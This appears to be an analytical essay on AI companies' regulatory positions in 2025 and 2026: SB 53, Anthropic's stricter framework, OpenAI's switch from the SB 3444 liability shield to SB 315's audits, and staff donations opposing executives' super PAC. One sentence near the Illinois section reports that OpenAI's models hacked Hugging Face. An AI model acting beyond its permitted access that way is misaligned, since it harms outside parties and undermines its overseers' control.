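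Most large developers signed the European Union's code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer's decision to sign is weak evidence of its motives, because the AI Act binds developers whether they sign or not, and signing gives them a clearer way to show compliance.

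### Sacks's accusation and the replies

In October 2025 Clark published an essay comparing AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He argued that people had to master their fear of the creature to understand and tame it. The essay provoked Sacks's charge. Pietsch reported that Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

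Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) describes a longer reply that Amodei published. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and pointed to Anthropic's work with federal agencies.

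On start-ups, Amodei said that Anthropic had supported SB 53's $500 million exemption and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because it sold its models to tens of thousands of them.

The first point is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 hurts start-ups. Most start-ups don't train very large models, and one that does has to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, which would cost little compared with the training. Sacks may have had other state AI bills in mind when he wrote of a "frenzy", but then he would need evidence that Anthropic was behind them.

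The second point is less convincing. Anthropic can want as many start-ups as possible to buy its models and still want fewer to train competing ones. In his reply, Amodei explains why Anthropic would not want to harm companies that build on its Claude models, but he does not say how Anthropic would like the law to treat a new developer whose models could replace Claude.

Amodei had anticipated the accusation when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, telling KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". The exemption benefits start-ups whether he supported it because he cared about small companies or because he wanted to protect Anthropic's reputation.

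### What SB 53 costs Anthropic

Anthropic did not have to change much to comply with SB 53. The company said the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic already disclosed how it tested for the risks the bill covered. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that on 19 December, two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its compliance plan.

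A law like this can help a company that already does most of what it requires. Suppose Anthropic spends $20 million a year on testing and publishing safety reports, a rival spends $5 million, and the law requires $22 million of such work. Anthropic's costs would rise by $2 million and the rival's by $17 million. Anthropic addressed competition in its endorsement, writing that without the law, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete, while the law would create "a level playing field". This is a safety argument, but a level playing field would also benefit Anthropic commercially.

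But the benefit is small. If the rival has $10 billion in revenue, the extra $17 million is 0.17% of it, which won't drive the company out of the market. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. The developers that face the full duties are the best able to pay for them, so SB 53 offers little protection from competition.

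SB 53 does limit Anthropic's freedom somewhat. A company is most likely to find a voluntary promise inconvenient when a competitor is about to overtake it. Anthropic can still weaken its framework then, but it must publicly justify the change within 30 days. The law also gave employees a legal right to report Anthropic's failures to the state.

Endorsing SB 53 also put Anthropic at political risk. Sacks attacked the company within weeks, and the federal government is both its customer and a potential regulator. Anthropic could not have known how strongly the White House would react, but it knew that most of its industry opposed the bill. Its endorsement is better evidence of sincerity than a general call for regulation would have been. But because SB 53 required so little, endorsing it is weaker evidence than supporting SB 1047's audits and liability would have been.

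### Chips, distillation and open-weight models

The case against Anthropic is stronger where its safety proposals would also protect its sales. For example, Anthropic wants the United States to stop selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called strict export controls crucial to American leadership in AI. Amodei argues that China cannot make enough chips of its own to build more powerful models than the United States, and that an authoritarian government with the best models could gain permanent military superiority or repress its people more thoroughly. But the controls would also deprive Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors of computing power.

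Many American politicians who own no stake in Anthropic support chip controls for the same reasons. Their support makes the argument more credible, but it isn't evidence of how much the commercial benefit matters to Anthropic. The position also has a downside for the company, since it puts Anthropic at odds with Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips and has lobbied against the controls.

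Anthropic has a more direct commercial interest in preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that distils Claude can offer some of its abilities without paying for all the research behind them. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Amodei argues on safety grounds that distillation lets China partly evade the chip controls and stay within a few months of the best American models. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic also proposed that developers report distillation attacks to the government and to each other.

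Critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development. They also point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026). The settlement makes Anthropic's complaint about copying look inconsistent, but it doesn't affect whether distillation helps an authoritarian government catch up.

In July 2026 these disagreements led to a public dispute over open-weight models, whose files anyone may download and run. A Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions. On 24 July technology companies published an open letter opposing the restrictions, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories,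 including Nvidia and Amazon. The letter's supporters argued that open models let outside researchers find weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a widely used technique.

Like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models. They signed after first holding back, but Anthropic did not sign. Sacks and others accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

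On 27 July Amodei replied in a post published by Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or hostile governments, because they "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

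Amodei agreed with the letter that open models increase competition and give customers more control, but he disagreed that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a model's release.

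The commercial effect of mandatory testing would depend on what counts as passing. A closed model that can explain how to make a biological weapon might pass if its developer blocks dangerous requests and watches for misuse, while an equally capable open model might fail because anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. Amodei wrote that open models are hard to monitor and impossible to withdraw. A test that applies equally to both could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market while their closed rivals remained on sale. Meta faced the same difficulty under the 2023 licensing proposals and SB 1047.

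Amodei's objection to a ban also applies to his own proposal if only the United States adopts it. A Chinese developer could refuse the test and publish its model anyway. Criminals would still use the model, but law-abiding American companies would not, which would leave Anthropic with one fewer competitor. Amodei recognised part of this problem, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons. Until China cooperates, the rule would increase American developers' sales more than it would protect people from foreign models, though it would still apply to models released by American companies.

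*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, an assessment by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found Anthropic's worries about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

Two facts count against the idea that Anthropic was simply protecting its sales. It publicly rejected a ban while the government was considering one, even though a ban would have helped it most. It also refused to sign a letter that its two largest closed-model rivals had signed, and so drew criticism it could easily have avoided. But Anthropic would also gain from the narrower measures it proposed, so these facts don't show whether it would still want chip controls and action against distillation if they reduced its sales.

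Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence on that point, although it did not concern regulation. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026. Anthropic gave up business with a very large customer to keep those limits.

### Rules stricter than transparency

Some safety advocates have criticised Anthropic for asking for too little. In September 2025 they could fairly say that Anthropic basically opposed regulation beyond transparency. It had told Newsom only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. When it endorsed SB 53, it praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It asked that future rules require more detail about tests and let regulators update the requirements, but it had not proposed giving anyone the power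 to block the release of a dangerous model.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". He said Anthropic had supported disclosure first because nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules. He added that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, had since made the danger clear. The framework published with his essay is much stricter than either state law.

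| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | Anthropic's June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold for the full duties | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Financial threshold | More than $500 million in revenue | At least $500 million in revenue | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
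| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses how far it used outsiders | Same | Mandatory |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Rise with repeated violations and global revenue |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Yes, possibly through a court |

Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would examine a developer's most capable models and publish their own view of the risks. A government agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases if the evaluation was inadequate or found a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would not need permission before each release, so this is not licensing, but the agency's power would still be much stronger than anything in SB 53. It would also be stronger than anything in OpenAI's plan, in which an evaluator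 cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out.

The new financial threshold has two possible explanations. A developer with little revenue can still train a dangerous model if investors give it enough money, so counting research spending closes a gap in SB 53. It would also extend the rules to well-funded newcomers that might soon compete with Anthropic. But very few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on research, and one that did could afford an evaluator, so the threshold would do little to protect Anthropic from competition.

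Anthropic became more cautious when it turned the framework into a draft bill. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the Commerce Department would ask a federal judge to stop a release under the October draft. The government would have to show a risk of harm roughly as large as what SB 53 defines as catastrophic. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not affect the evaluators' independence.

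The draft would also prevent any other federal agency from suspending a model. Anthropic had a direct interest in that clause, because it would have protected the company from the kind of order that had just cost it money. In the summer the government had used export controls to force the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, after a dispute over how serious a security flaw was. A safety researcher could also want a judge to check such decisions, since an agency might use safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked.

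In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing that legislation include rules to control the pace of frontier development and "speed limits" to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. The advocates' criticism from September 2025 was accurate at the time, but Anthropic's position has changed.

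The change is what one would expect if Anthropic had meant "not yet" in 2024, whereas OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. But Anthropic's newer proposals have not yet hurt it much. Quartz (2026) noted that Trump's executive order asked only for voluntary access to models before release. When Clark renewed Anthropic's call for regulation in October, he said that Trump opposed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). A company can safely propose a strict law that it doesn't expect to pass, as Altman may have done in 2023. Anthropic has at least published detailed terms, given lawmakers a draft and promised substantial funding, which makes it harder to back out.

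Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared his latest essay. One day's rise is very weak evidence that investors expected regulation to help Anthropic, as the moat claim implies it would, because share prices move for many reasons.

### Safety researchers at Anthropic

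When a company asks for strict rules, its safety researchers have less room to ask for stricter ones. Jan Leike differed only slightly from Amodei when he signed the employees' letter supporting SB 1047. TechSpot reported that another Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026 after warning that the AI race could cause human extinction. This suggests serious disagreement about the danger, but the warning was not advice on a particular law.

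Anthropic and its staff may also agree because of how the company hires. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asked them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies would copy the practice. This fits the selection account. It also gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support regulation that is unrelated to keeping out competitors, namely attracting recruits.

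## Illinois in 2026: OpenAI drops a liability shield

In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded AI developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Some of its employees were disappointed. About five weeks later the company disowned the shield and endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, which requires annual outside audits. Staff disagreement may have contributed to the reversal, but legal scholars and a rival developer had also attacked the shield by then, and the bill's sponsor had said it probably would not survive.

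### What SB 3444 offered developers

State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on 4 February. It dealt with "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

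A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would escape liability if it had published a safety protocol and a test report, and had followed the protocol before releasing the model. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and security. The report had to give the test results and explain what the developer had done about any risks it found. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets and security. It could skip both if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

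Accident victims can normally win a lawsuit by showing that a company was negligent. SB 3444 would have removed that option. Suppose a developer publishes a thin plan with one weak test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, runs the test and releases the model, and a terrorist uses it to kill 200 people. The victims' families might prove that any competent developer would have tested more thoroughly, but they would still lose unless they could prove recklessness. If the attack killed or injured only 20 people, it would fall below the bill's threshold, and the victims could still sue for negligence.

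Two law professors criticised this bargain in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that liability for highly dangerous activities usually doesn't depend on a company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill "pretty indefensible", because developers would get near-total protection in return for very little. The bill also set no penalty for companies that published nothing, which would have kept the liability they already had.

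Cunningham called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI", according to *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Under the bill, a developer that already had a similar safety protocol could comply by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by signing an agreement with a federal agency. This supports Cunningham's description, since OpenAI had asked California for much the same thing in 2025.

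### From April to July

Wired reported OpenAI's support for the bill on 9 April. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team had testified that state laws could be useful if they led toward harmony with federal rules, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising. On 14 April Politico reported that Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping liability relief. OpenAI told Politico that month that it wanted penalties similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 did not contain such penalties.

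Anthropic publicly opposed the bill the same week. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", Munis reported. Anthropic backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety and child-protection plans and report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

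The evidence of staff objections comes from Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, published in June. It reported that OpenAI employees had expressed disappointment about the company's support for SB 3444, and that OpenAI dropped its support in the following weeks. It did not say how many employees objected, exactly when, or whether they worked on safety. One employee told the newsletter that colleagues had raised concerns with the global affairs team about some of OpenAI's policy actions and about a super PAC. The employee also said that colleagues had pressed the team's chief, Chris Lehane, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May.

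In the week of 11 May Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Around 13 May OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in its policy newsletter, *Intelligence as a Utility*. Anthropic also endorsed SB 315. On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to the committee that assigns bills, the last action recorded on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Five days later the House passed SB 315. The votes were 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the law firm Akerman. Legislators sent the bill to Governor JB Pritzker on 26 June, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and he signed it on 6 July.

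### What SB 315 adds

Most of SB 315 resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, including the revenue threshold for the full duties. Where those two laws differ on reporting deadlines and fines, SB 315 follows New York's stricter version. Unlike SB 53, it also protects contractors who report dangers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

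The main addition is that, from 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and its report must describe each failure to comply and recommend improvements. The company must publish at least a summary within 30 days of receiving the report. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, noted in the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI* that auditors may not have financial conflicts of interest and that their pay may not depend on what they find.

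Safety advocates had tried and failed to get audits into both earlier laws. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024, would also have required audits, but it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. An auditor under SB 315 mainly checks whether a company keeps its own promises, so a developer that promised only weak safeguards could pass.

Companies may even fare better in the audit if their commitments are vague. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) supports the law but notes that some companies' safety frameworks say only that they "may" seek outside advice. An auditor can't find that a company broke such a promise. A company that promises five specific tests and completes four will get a worse report than one that promises to test "as appropriate" and completes one.

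### Why OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI says it never wanted the shield. Niedermeyer wrote that the company had supported SB 3444 as a step toward common national standards, had been "silent" on liability, and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. The structure of the bill makes this hard to believe. The bill made publishing the safety protocol and the test report a condition of the shield and did not otherwise require it. Without the shield, the bill would have contained almost nothing for OpenAI to support. The best argument for OpenAI's explanation is that the company was already talking about penalties in April, so it may have expected legislators to rewrite the bill.

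Staff pressure is a plausible cause of the endorsement, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for researchers and Anthropic had just taken the more popular side. But the dates are too vague to establish this. If the tense meeting with Lehane took place after 13 May, it can't have caused the endorsement, though earlier complaints might have. Staff pressure is also hard to separate from bad publicity. Employees may have learned of the testimony from Wired, and their complaints may have worried executives more because outsiders were saying the same things.

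The bill's poor prospects could explain why OpenAI gave up the shield, even if its views on liability had not changed. Once the sponsor had said that the liability relief would probably be removed, OpenAI was taking criticism for a benefit it did not expect to receive. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also gave the bill little chance, citing the group's own poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The sponsor's remark is better evidence, because the Secure AI Project backed the competing bill. But poor prospects don't explain why OpenAI went on to endorse audits, since it could have let SB 3444 die and said nothing about SB 315.

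Lehane offered a broader explanation, which he calls "reverse federalism". Since Congress had not passed a national law, OpenAI would persuade large states to copy one another until their rules amounted to a national standard. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (20 May 2026), he said he had modelled the plan on the technology industry's lobbying on data privacy, which had won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely regarded those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they prevented people from suing. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong AI rules, which could also help reverse the public's growing opposition to AI.

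The Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, describes reverse federalism more critically, as support for permissive laws in the largest states after the push for federal preemption stalled. Both descriptions fit SB 315 better than SB 3444, because neither California nor New York had given developers a liability shield. But a company that wanted identical state laws should have asked Illinois to leave out the audits, which neither other state required.

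Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, expected OpenAI to do exactly that. OpenAI had subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. He told Politico that the company had consistently tried to weaken state safety bills, and that everything it did before Illinois looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", so he doubted that it had been following a plan all along. But its endorsement of audits pleasantly surprised him. He thought it looked more like a deliberate reset, perhaps because OpenAI had realised that some of its earlier tactics weren't working. Since Calvin had good reason to distrust the company, his view is fairly strong evidence that its position had changed, but weaker evidence of why, because he was also watching from outside.

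OpenAI may have expected SB 315 to pass with the audits included. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill that is going to pass, and it gains more influence over the next one. The lopsided votes fit this explanation, although they came after the endorsement and may partly reflect it. That expectation and the shield's poor prospects would explain most of what OpenAI did. Staff objections may have brought the decision forward or made it firmer, but nothing public shows that OpenAI would have acted differently without them.

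Dated internal messages would help most, because they could show whether executives discussed employees' complaints before 13 May and whether anyone at OpenAI had asked Cunningham to remove the shield before Wired's report. OpenAI's comments on drafts of SB 315 would show whether it tried to weaken the audits before accepting them. Another test would be a state whose legislature was ready to pass a liability shield and whose press was paying no attention. OpenAI would oppose the shield there too if it had changed its mind or feared its own staff, but would probably accept it if its only reasons for dropping the Illinois shield were bad publicity and poor odds of passage.

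OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the change lasted. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists independent audits among the core elements of a national standard. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI also endorsed California bills, including one on AI-assisted biological threats. But those endorsements came after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, which gave the company a new reason to want visible safeguards.

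### Liability, audits and the moat claim

Suppose an audit costs a company $10 million a year, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that leads to a $20 billion court judgment against it. The expected cost of liability is $20 million a year, only twice that of the audit. But the company can budget for the audit, while the judgment could bankrupt it, so investors may care much more about a liability shield than the expected costs suggest. A company that gives up the hope of a shield and accepts a yearly audit takes on a small, certain cost and loses a large benefit that it was unlikely to need.

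Audits and liability can also reinforce each other. An audit report that lists every time a developer departed from its own safety framework would help a victim trying to prove negligence. SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but ordinary negligence law still applies. By accepting audits without a liability shield, OpenAI took on some legal risk in addition to the price of the audits.

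However, Levi and colleagues list nothing in the signed law like SB 3261's proposed liability for harm to children. For a company whose chatbot has many young users, such lawsuits are a much more immediate danger than lawsuits over a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic could both support SB 315 without accepting that liability.

The moat claim is only partly true of the audits. An audit is largely a fixed cost, so it takes a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so a $10 million audit would take about 0.02% of it. A developer just above the revenue threshold would pay a far larger share. But few companies that train models this large have revenue near the threshold, and the cost would rarely drive one out of business.

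The opponents of SB 315 fit the claim even less well. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill, although its members Google and Meta could pay for an audit more easily than OpenAI could. The association and other trade groups argued that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. A group backed by Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, though it would have exempted nearly all the start-ups such a firm invests in. Transformer took OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements as a sign that leading developers did not expect compliance to be onerous. That would explain their support even if they had no wish to hurt rivals.

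SB 3444 would have given large developers a clearer advantage. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A start-up with a smaller model would have remained liable for negligence in a catastrophe, while the largest companies would not. Small models are less likely to cause such harm, so the advantage might have been worth little in practice. Anthropic would have shared in this advantage but opposed the bill.

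OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about how far audits should go. Anthropic has backed a proposal in Massachusetts that would require leading companies to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. Such an evaluator could call a model dangerous even if its developer had kept every promise. Lehane wants states to keep to the elements that California, New York and Illinois have adopted and leave highly technical reviews to the federal government.

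## Election money: employees against their own executives

US federal campaigns must publicly report the name and employer of anyone who gives a candidate more than $200. An AI company employee who donates to a politician their boss wants to defeat is therefore publicly spending their own money, which makes the gift harder to dismiss than a remark in an interview. Before the congressional elections of November 2026, dozens of employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave to candidates and groups that favoured stricter AI rules, while OpenAI's president and his wife gave far more to the other side.

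### The two camps

Leading the Future, the larger network, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing, according to Fortune (2025). It works through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements and does not have to disclose its donors. The network wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws, though it denies that it opposes all rules.

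Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reported that Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their venture capital firm gave the network a combined $50 million. According to Leading the Future, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, promised another $50 million. They have paid half of it, $12.5 million each.

Public First, the main network on the other side, consists of a nonprofit called Public First Action and three super PACs. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift in February 2026, saying it did not "want to sit on the sidelines" (quoted in Futurism), and by October it had given the nonprofit at least $40 million. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, though it is unclear whether this applied to both gifts. Such a condition has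 a limited effect if the nonprofit has other donors, because Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free the other donors' money for campaigning. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June 2026 as a super PAC for technology workers and trade unions. In *Guardrails Alliance*, Constantin (2026) described it as a $5 million effort, but by the end of that month it had reported only about $742,000 in receipts, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC.

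### What employees gave

Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Many of the gifts went to two Democrats running for Congress: Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047. The super PAC Dream NYC supported Bores. Some donors appear in more than one row of the table.

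| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 16 OpenAI employees | Alex Bores | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Scott Wiener | $93,000 |
| 2 OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |
| 1 OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Alex Bores | $254,000 |
| 34 Anthropic employees | Scott Wiener | About $200,000 |
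| 5 Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2 million |
| 1 Anthropic employee | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| 1 Google DeepMind employee | Public First | $250,000 |
| 4 Google DeepMind employees | Scott Wiener | About $19,000 |

In early June 2026, Transformer's donation tracker listed 11 donors to Bores or Wiener who named OpenAI as their employer, and only one OpenAI donor to Leading the Future, Greg Brockman. The 11 had given $103,050 in total, while Brockman had given $12.5 million, about 120 times as much.

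Contribution limits explain part of this gap. A person may give a candidate no more than $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, and nine of the 11 had given the full $7,000 to at least one of the two men. Donations to super PACs have no limit. The dollar totals therefore mostly reflect how rich the donors are and whether they chose to use a super PAC. The number of donors is a better measure of what staff want, although it is small.

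The employees' money also came from very few people. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reported in July that seven current OpenAI employees had given Guardrails Alliance more than $215,000, including $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. He also gave the full amount in the table's Dream NYC row for OpenAI. Including his gifts to candidates, he had given at least $428,000 in total. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, including $250,000 from Kate Woolverton, a software engineer.

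Giving was more widespread at Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 direct campaign donations from Anthropic employees by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000, and 162 from OpenAI employees, worth more than $300,000. Anthropic's donors gave an average of over $12,500 each, which implies about 70 donors. The median was $6,500, so a few large donors raised the average here too.

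Google's employees and executives also split, though less sharply than OpenAI's. By early June, Google employees had given about $80,000 to Wiener and $74,000 to Bores, according to Transformer's tracker. Six people at Google, including Karan Bhatia, its vice president for government affairs, and Kent Walker, another executive, gave a total of $18,500 to Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska. None of the six gave to Wiener or Bores. They may have had reasons unrelated to AI, and their total was far smaller than Brockman's gift.

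Filings can also list the wrong employer. Transformer found $17,500 in donations from someone listed as an OpenAI employee who had left for Anthropic in 2024. Its tracker also includes Cullen O'Keefe among 11 OpenAI donors, but he had already left the company when he supported SB 1047 in 2024. Unless he has returned, the correct count is 10 or fewer.

### How many donors did safety work

Campaign filings don't reliably show which donors are safety researchers, because donors list titles such as "researcher" or "member of technical staff". Journalists have identified some of the safety researchers. Of the seven OpenAI employees who gave to Guardrails Alliance, at least four did safety work. Gabriel Wu is a safety researcher, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe are alignment researchers, and Cerón Uribe had worked since 2022 on ways to reduce AI's harms to society. Guardrails Alliance had not named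 the other three.

Wu, Steele and Wolfe also gave the maximum to both Bores and Wiener. Transformer wrote that many of the largest campaign donors at OpenAI appeared to work in safety-related areas, but gave no number. At Anthropic, Jan Leike, who led the Alignment Science team until May 2026, gave more than $24,000 to candidates and further sums to Public First's super PACs. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind in July, gave at least half of the money Wiener received from DeepMind employees. Woolverton's job title does not show whether she worked on safety.

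Cerón Uribe said in a statement to WIRED that he gave because he feared four years of research would "have gone to waste" unless it led to rules holding companies accountable. He named Brockman as one of the billionaires trying to keep AI unregulated. Turner told Mission Local that he gave partly because few US laws required developers to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. Both men wanted the government to impose duties on their own employers, as the stricter-staff claim predicts.

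### The dispute inside OpenAI

OpenAI employees had complained about Leading the Future before the donations became public. At the tense meeting with Chris Lehane in May 2026, they asked the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a statement to staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026).

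OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". It said that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal, and that OpenAI did not direct the group's activities or have "visibility into their operations". It also said the company had given nothing to any super PAC or candidate. Employees were also free to donate, it added, and spoke for themselves when they did.

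Some safety staff welcomed the statement. Wolfe said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said that "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost". His remark suggests that researchers were dealing with congressional offices themselves and needed a way to show that Brockman's group did not speak for their employer.

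Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants, because OpenAI's executives fund it. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI's leadership, quoted him while arguing that the separation between the company and Leading the Future mainly served to reassure employees. If Kasten is right, a safety researcher who recommends stricter rules to a congressional aide may be contradicting what the aide believes is OpenAI's position, even when the company's formal position is closer to the researcher's.

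Transformer found other evidence that OpenAI and the super PAC were not fully separate. Lehane had advised on the creation of Leading the Future and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles thought he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when Transformer asked. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, texted Transformer that four entities funded his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the super PAC's leaders rather than with him.

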